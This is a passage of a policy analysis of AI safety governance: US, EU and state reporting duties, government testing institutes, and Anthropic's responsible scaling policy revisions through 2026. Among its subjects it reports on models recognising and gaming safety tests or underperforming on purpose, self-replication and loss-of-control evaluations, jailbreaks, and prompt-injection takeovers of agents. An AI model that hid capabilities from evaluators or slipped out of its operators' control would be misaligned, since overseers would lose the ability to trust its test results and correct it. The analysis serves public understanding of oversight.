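The closest surviving duty is in the EU, where developers must notify the European Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP within two weeks, a deadline that can fall well before training ends. The notice has legal consequences that the American reports lacked, because the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The duty is also set by law, so the Commission cannot cancel it alone. But the EU doesn't require quarterly reports on planned runs or a register of large clusters, either of which could help the Commission notice an undeclared run.

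California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries may warn officials about a model before its public release, which was one aim of the federal duty. But they contain the company's own conclusions about risk, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to report planned training runs or cluster locations, which Biden's order did. The law requires developers to describe their protections for model weights in a published safety framework rather than in these summaries. The office mostly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and without AI specialists it would struggle to judge whether a summary understates the risk. It can alert other agencies, but SB 53 gives it no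 power to delay a model.

Reporting training runs has spread much less than other safety ideas. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine American, European and voluntary frameworks, found four measures in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Many also require incident reports, which are due within 72 hours in New York. The states followed Biden's order more closely on the compute threshold than on the duty to report training runs above it.

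### New reporting proposals in Washington

Federal interest returned in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Loesel (2026) wrote in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that an administration that had dropped Biden's order within hours of taking office was now considering something "remarkably similar, and arguably more intrusive". The order Trump signed in June created a voluntary programme that gives the government access to models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. But Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) says the new order explicitly rules out licensing, and interprets it as an attempt to learn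 about advanced models without an approval process.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25. The bill would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about a dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident within seven days, and the department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A month later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which combines mandatory incident reports with independent audits and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena,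 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Some companies now wanted legal duties too. OpenAI asked Congress to require incident reporting, independent assessment and tests that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Later that month, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

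These proposals differ from the 2023 duty mostly in their timing. Under the quarterly rule, Commerce would have heard about a large run up to six months before it began. Under Moran's bill, Commerce would hear only after a developer had found something dangerous, and a developer that ran poor tests might find nothing. An October 2026 proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, comes closer to the original idea. It would have companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, so officials would learn about the development process as well as its results (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

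### Whether legal form or lack of support explains the repeal

The duty's legal form made it easy to repeal. Trump's order revoked dozens of Biden's orders at once, and needed neither a vote in Congress nor a specific argument against training reports. A final Commerce rule would have taken longer to remove, but the fate of another Biden rule suggests that it would not have lasted either. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of advanced chips and, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains, of model weights above a compute threshold. It was a published regulation with a compliance date of May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

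The comparison is imperfect, because the Diffusion Rule threatened a great deal of revenue. Nvidia fought it and welcomed its end, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported. The training reports would have taken a few rich companies some weeks of staff time, so industry had less reason to oppose them. But few people outside the circle that had proposed the reports defended them. Confidentiality probably made this worse, because no journalist, insurer or academic had ever used the reports or lost anything visible when they stopped. Trump had also promised voters that he would repeal the order, as the Center for American Progress recalls in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

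The cloud rule is better evidence that support mattered, because its identity checks rested on Trump's 2021 order, which the January 2025 repeal left in place. Both presidents had endorsed this legal basis, but Commerce had not finished the rule four years after the order. The companies it would have covered opposed it, and no comparable group pressed for it.

The reporting duty therefore ended more because it lacked support than because it rested on an executive order, though the two are linked. A statute would have prevented a president from ending the duty alone, but Congress would have had to pass it. Since April 2026, more politicians and companies have wanted the government to know about dangerous models, but most of them are asking for tests and incident reports. Few people in Washington still advocate what Biden's order required, which was advance notice of large training runs.

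## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the government institutes that run them

The tests that politicians and companies have been requesting since April 2026 follow a design from May 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out what to test for, who should do the testing and what a developer should do about a bad result. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, GovAI and the Alignment Research Center. Within six months the British and American governments had announced institutes to run such tests, and two of the authors later took senior posts at those institutes. The tests are now routine at the leading companies, but a bad result still seldom decides whether a company releases a model.

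### The design of 2023

Developers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and toxic language. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to add tests for extreme risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, along with alignment evaluations to measure whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, help with weapons, deceive people, and copy itself to other machines and earn the money to run them. Some, such as a model's awareness that someone is testing it, matter mainly because they would help a model escape human oversight.

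The developer's staff would test first because they know the model best and have the fullest access to it. Outside researchers would get access for their own studies, and independent auditors would judge whether the model was safe to release. The authors acknowledged that few such auditors existed in 2023.

Under this plan, a sufficiently worrying result should delay a training run or pause one already under way. The developer could then study the cause, change the training method or train a smaller model. Before release, the results would help the developer decide whether to release the model, and with what safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted developers to test highly capable models before using them internally, since a coding assistant could insert subtle flaws into the company's software. They thought a risky training run might one day need approval from an auditor or regulator,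 and they suggested that governments require outside audits by law.

### How an evaluation works

Anthropic published a biological weapons test in May 2025 in the system card (safety report) for its model Claude Opus 4. The test was based on a threat model, a concrete account of how harm would come about, in which people with little expertise want a biological weapon and the AI model supplies knowledge they lack. Testers can't let volunteers build a weapon, so Anthropic used a task that stands in for the hard part and gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon. A control group had only the internet, while another group could also use Claude Opus 4.

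Testers then have to get the model to show the most it can do, a step they call elicitation. A model that refuses questions about pathogens would look harmless, so the participants used a version without the usual safeguards. Poor elicitation can hide an ability for a long time. Shevlane and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform much better.

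Graders gave the control group's plans an average of 25 percent and the Claude group's 63 percent, so access to the model multiplied the score by about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold increase would mean significant additional risk. The result was half that, but each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. At the extremes of those margins, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). Based on this and other tests, Anthropic decided that it could not rule out a need for stronger protections, and released the model with them.

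The threshold is the least scientific part of the procedure. No experiment has shown that a plan five times as good makes an attack significantly more likely, so the threshold depends on the judgement of Anthropic's staff.

Cyber tests leave less room for judgement, because an attack on a test machine either works or fails. Anthropic's Mythos wrote working attacks on the software vulnerabilities it found, in some cases for less than $50 a run, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Officials can check a working attack for themselves, but they have to trust an expert's estimate of how much a chatbot would help a novice in a laboratory. This is probably one reason government testing has since moved towards hacking.

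### What a good result leaves open

Even with good elicitation, testers may miss a route to disaster that nobody has thought of. Someone may later connect the model to tools that did not exist when it was tested. Tests of small models can also mislead a developer about a larger one, because some abilities appear only at greater scale.

A developer can also spoil a test by training the model to pass it, either deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in the training data. Shevlane and colleagues compare the deliberate version to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and suggest that auditors keep some tests private. They also worried that a model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. In December 2026 AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news feed carried a report from OpenAI that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. This most affects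 alignment evaluations, because they measure what a model tends to do. A model could also fail a capability test on purpose, though further training on the task can sometimes reveal the hidden ability.

### The institutes and the people who joined them

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute at its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The institute grew out of a taskforce led by the investor Ian Hogarth. Jade Leung, who wrote the 2023 design with 20 co-authors, became the institute's chief technology officer after helping to found GovAI and then working at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to lead research there, and David Krueger, an academic who works on existential risk from AI, was a founding research director.

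The Biden administration announced an American institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Paul Christiano, another of the 21 authors and the founder of the Alignment Research Center, became its head of AI safety in April 2024. That August the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

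For about a year, some of the people who had designed the method ran it at government institutes in two countries. Companies gave them access to models voluntarily, and neither institute could stop a release.

### New names and new directors

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK body the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The originators kept their access. Leung stayed and later that year also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

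The American institute changed far more. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left within weeks of Trump's return to office. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and international competition.

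CAISI nevertheless gained access to more companies' models in May 2026, when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, which evaluators need to draw out a model's capabilities well. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities.

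Its leadership was much less stable. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and lasted less than a week. The administration forced him out for having worked at Anthropic, with which it was then in conflict, according to a Washington Post report cited by 张 in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Shevlane and colleagues cite Burns's research on detecting when a language model misreports what it knows. Three years after their paper, a background in this kind of work had apparently become a reason to exclude someone, at least when it included a job at a company in conflict with the administration. This fits Belfield's forecast of a more political debate better than the forecast that more famous scientists would displace the community.

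The next director, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI was then given its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

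By November 2026 the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could now alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

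### Whether the tests still cover loss of control

Loss of control means that a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Tests for it are easier to cut than tests for hacking or weapons, because fewer officials regard the danger as real. If the institutes' purpose narrowed when they were renamed, their publications from before and after should show the change.

In May 2024 the British institute published results from testing five models on chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous action, and how easily users could get around their safeguards. Two months after the renaming, it released RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining computing power and its own weights. The work on RepliBench had probably begun under the old name, but the institute continued this kind of research, and in July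 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. That December it reported that models' success rate on self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

The 2023 design by Shevlane and colleagues did not include the work on bias that Kyle ruled out. They mention bias as something that existing tests already measured. The British institute's purpose therefore hardly narrowed when judged against their list of dangerous capabilities. Its published work on loss of control grew.

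The American record suggests the opposite. The joint tests of late 2024 covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. AI development is relevant to loss of control because a model that can build better models could speed up progress beyond what people can supervise. Lutnick's 2025 instructions did not list loss of control as a priority. In September 2025, CAISI published a long evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. This is useful safety work, but CAISI also compared the models' prices and counted how often they repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives. Neither measures extreme risk, and both serve the rivalry with China, so that part of the evaluation was a repurposing of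 safety testing.

The emphasis on hacking grew in 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. Loss of control returned to the federal agenda through a different body, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control" at its first meeting in October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

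The American centre, CAISI, therefore seems to have narrowed its purpose to national security and competition, though the evidence is incomplete. It never published most of its 40 evaluations, and some of the unpublished ones may have covered loss of control. There can be good reasons for secrecy. Shevlane and colleagues warned that published results could encourage weapons programmes and that elicitation methods could help attackers. But the centre used to publish reports and then stopped, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Without the reports, outsiders can't check whether it tests for loss of control.

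### Germany's institute and the dispute over its scope

Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026 to create a national AI institute. Its tasks include assessing AI risks, reviewing laws for use in a crisis and improving exchange with other states, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The government formally launched the institute on August 31. It studies how reliably AI systems work and how to protect them from attack and misuse, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

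Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the decision to create the institute carries out a promise Germany made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. The government took inspiration from the British institute. For now, the German one exists only as a "virtual" institution that draws on the Federal Office for Information Security for security and the Federal Network Agency for safety.

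The institute's scope is still unsettled. The council's decision seems to refer mainly to the cybersecurity problems that advanced models pose for Germany. A group of researchers had proposed a broader design in October 2025, and several policy proposals would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as loss of control. The digital ministry has promised to widen the scope in a second phase but has not fully specified its limits. It also wants the institute to assess the opportunities that advanced models bring, which the 2023 design did not include. That work could compete with risk testing for staff.

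Interest groups want the institute to be clearly separate from the two agencies, which are both regulators, because AI companies may share models more freely with a body that can't penalise them. The government agrees that the institute should have no regulatory powers. The institute would then have to rely on the European Commission or national regulators to act on a dangerous result.

Germany came to the idea two and a half years after Bletchley and two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking abilities. That timing may explain the early emphasis on cybersecurity. It also fits Finnemore and Sikkink's account, in which late adopters take up a norm for their own reasons.

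### Whether results change releases

Government tests have led companies to fix their products. In 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another trick, they let an attacker take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but it lost almost nothing by doing so. A harder test of the government's influence is whether a company will hold back a finished model.

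OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on July 9, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Shevlane and colleagues had wanted a guaranteed period for testing before release, and here the government obtained one. But the delay came before the results, so it doesn't show whether a bad result would have stopped the launch.

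The government went further with Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force two models off the market over their hacking abilities. According to 张, CAISI, the institute the government had built to test models, played no central part in that decision. It was also not among the agencies that officials named in July for a new programme on software vulnerabilities.

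Companies' own testing has improved among the leading firms but remains limited elsewhere. In its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven firms (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The July 2026 edition covers nine firms, and the same three have the highest grade for risk assessment, a C+. Meta received a D+ after running more tests than before, xAI received a D-, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

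The grades are the opinions of a seven-person panel that includes Krueger and Robert Trager of GovAI, so the originators' circle is partly grading how well companies follow its own ideas. The panel also relied on public documents and on a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. Its specific findings are more informative than the letter grades. No company had tested the flagship models in the index with a human uplift trial of the kind Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4. Almost none had a genuinely independent review of its evaluations, and developers paid some of the outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, the reverse of the order that Shevlane and colleagues recommended.

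The panel found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed danger threshold to a decision about release. Without one, a company can run every test in the 2023 design and still release any system it chooses. None of the three government institutes can overrule the company, so the effect of a bad result depends on what the company has promised to do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that companies had "backed away from earlier commitments" to release new systems only with safety measures that match their capabilities.

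## Responsible scaling policies and the dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of September 2023, which followed METR's approach, committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in February 2026. No new minister or owner had taken over the idea. Anthropic's own staff rewrote the policy, so a loss of access inside the company cannot explain why the policy became weaker.

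### Capability levels, safeguards and the pause

Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as an attempt to address risks that are absent when it writes the rules but could emerge quickly. In September 2023, language models were mostly chat programs, and nobody could specify the right protections for models several generations away. Anthropic therefore made its promises conditional on its models' capabilities and grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more.

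The pause gave the safeguards a deadline. If unfinished security work would delay a June launch until September, executives had a reason to hire more security engineers in January. Anthropic wanted this pressure, and it also hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that evidence of a crossed threshold would persuade governments to act. Some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by foreign states, would probably be too hard for one company to build alone, and Anthropic hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards.

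### The biological-weapons threshold and ASL-3

Anthropic's weapons threshold, CBRN-3, covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. METR quotes the definition in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, after its weapons-planning trial with Claude Opus 4.

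Half of ASL-3 concerns what users can get from the model. Anthropic had published its plans for this in October 2024, with four layers of defence. If a biology graduate asks how to make a virus more infectious, access controls first determine whether the account is an ordinary one or belongs to a vetted research partner with looser limits. Classifiers, separate models trained to recognise dangerous content, then check the question and the answer as the model writes it, and can stop the answer halfway. Afterwards, a model that needs little computing power scans the conversation and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. If the graduate has found a jailbreak, a form of words that gets around the safeguards, staff patch the gap and retrain the classifiers on it.

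The other half protects the model's weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model without classifiers. Anthropic planned to require approval from more than one person for access to the weights, and to plant fake weight files as traps for intruders.

Anthropic narrowed the security requirements of its ASL-3 standard in the same month that it activated the standard. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective May 14, 2025, extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This reasoning is plausible, but an outsider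 can't tell whether the company had corrected a mistake or lowered a standard that it was about to miss.

The policy did produce safeguards that might otherwise have come later or not at all. Anthropic says the ASL-3 requirement pushed it to develop better classifiers, and some competitors have since built similar ones to guard against biological weapons.

### Twenty signatories and twelve policies

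According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies. Four more joined later. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025, so eight of the twenty signatories had not kept their promise to publish, which is the easiest one to check.

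METR also checked the twelve policies for nine elements.

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| A process for updates | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
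| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Six policies contained all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Cohere's had only four. The elements that every company copied are easy to promise, while most of the elements that some companies left out could delay a product or reveal that it was dangerous. When METR first made the comparison in August 2024, it found capability thresholds in every policy it studied. This pattern is roughly what Finnemore and Sikkink's account predicts for late adopters.

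METR counted whether each policy contains an element, but the element can still be weakly worded. OpenAI asks whether a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as other companies' models improve. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a company could argue that its model would not if a rival already sells one that is just as helpful. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards". xAI's policy describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

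### Exceptions and looser tests before 2026

Anthropic had been loosening its policy since October 2024. In a review of the first year, it reported completing one round of evaluations three days late and leaving some basic elicitation techniques out of others. In one field, its tests were not designed to show the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created much risk. Version 2.0 of the policy then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

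This change had technical reasons. Teams had been rushing tests to meet the three-month deadline, and nobody could predict capabilities well enough to justify a precise margin. Version 2.0 also changed what would happen if a model could copy itself and survive on its own. That ability would now prompt further tests and faster preparation instead of the stronger safeguards required under version 1.0. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below.

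The pause commitment had always contained an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0 required much less. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, while the main text described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

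### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24. For each capability threshold, it lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do. A second list contains measures Anthropic believes every frontier developer should take to keep the risk of catastrophe low, but the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

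Anthropic's own list and the industry-wide list are close at the lowest threshold, which covers models that could help people with basic training obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry-wide standard. The lists differ more for models that could help expert teams create weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The industry list includes security at about Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, which would protect model weights against theft by states. Anthropic's own list extends protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses and adds advice to policymakers about the threats. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any protection already in place.

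Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the previous policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to make the case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On February 10 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under Version 3.0, which replaced that policy two weeks later, the lowest remaining threshold for AI research was a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic had voluntarily done some of the work that crossing the old threshold would have required, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it no longer had to do that work for later models.

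Anthropic must still delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections. Anthropic must then delay until its own are at least as good. Neither rule applies when several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears.

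Instead of a pause, the policy requires more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify that danger. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must also approve the report. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

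The second addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that do not bind the company. Anthropic has met some of them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months early. The system had to match or beat the outsiders Anthropic pays to find jailbreaks. The company also published a long *Risk Report* (2026) in August. However, Anthropic set the roadmap's goals and wrote the risk report itself, and in both cases it mostly judged its own performance.

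### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It wanted to change the policy before reaching levels at which it might have to choose between stopping and breaking its commitment.

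Two of Anthropic's earlier hopes had also failed. The first was that crossing a threshold would be clear enough to convince others. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but such tests could not establish that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The second hope was that governments would step in. Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level. The safety community's loss of access in Washington therefore helped weaken a policy that its members still controlled.

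Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, led the development of version 3.0. Williams and Freund report another argument from him and Anthropic. If declaring a threshold crossed forces a company to stop or to buy very expensive security, its staff have a reason to find that the model falls just short. Removing that penalty, they argued, should make staff reports more honest. Karnofsky also argued that no company could yet reach the highest level of security on RAND's scale. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

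Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They accept that the collective action problem is real, and they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would break or use a footnote to avoid. They particularly value the reports on models used only internally. But they think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have shown the world that the company considered the danger serious, and that admitting high risk in a Risk Report while defending a release won't have the same effect. They also think a company that sees collective action as the problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic seemed to be doing less than its own reasoning called for. Williams and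 Freund belong to the originators' circle, since both wrote for GovAI and Markus Anderljung commented on their article.

They also worried that other companies would treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. The evidence is mixed. Stuart Russell's complaint in July 2026 that companies had backed away from earlier commitments fits the worry, but it does not show that Anthropic's decision was the cause. METR found in December 2025 that xAI had written conditions for halting deployment, but seven months later the Future of Life Institute's panel found no procedure connecting a crossed danger threshold to a release decision. xAI may have loosened its policy, or the panel may have wanted more than a written condition. Meta, by contrast, had increased its testing, and OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory tests that would also bind its competitors.

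### A threshold crossed under the new rules

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that the company could still pause whenever it thought that was right. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for novel weapons as the point at which a model can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. Version 3.4, in July, reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

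The threshold for automated AI research took the most work. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts it as crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much compute and find methods three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Double the rate means two such years in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily be enough. The July revision also excluded the case in which AI tools only prevent progress from slowing.

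On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its stock market flotation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A safety report dated one day earlier stated that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The documents are consistent because the report assesses a single model, while the filing forecasts the company's research.

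Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to have adequate safeguards or stop if it crossed a threshold. In November 2026, crossing one meant carrying out the company's own plan: research into stronger security, monitoring of all important AI development, tests of its models' alignment, and Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic announced the crossing before any released model had met the definition, which gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. But it made the announcement in a share prospectus, and securities law penalises companies that hide important risks from investors, so the new policy may not be the reason for the disclosure.

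### The charge of a broken promise

Some of Anthropic's supporters had understood the pause commitment as binding and felt misled when the company described it as conditional. Williams and Freund partly agree with them. The footnote had existed for years, but Anthropic had given the impression of a firm promise and had not corrected people who believed it. The exception's history weakens the company's defence, because in 2023 it covered only an emergency close to global catastrophe. Anyone who relied on that first version had good reason to expect Anthropic to pause even when facing ordinary competition.

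The criticism became much more public on November 18, 2026, days after the filing, when signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The center, whose political arm had helped sponsor California's SB 1047, cited the February decision on pauses. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported the institute's own criticism of the race.

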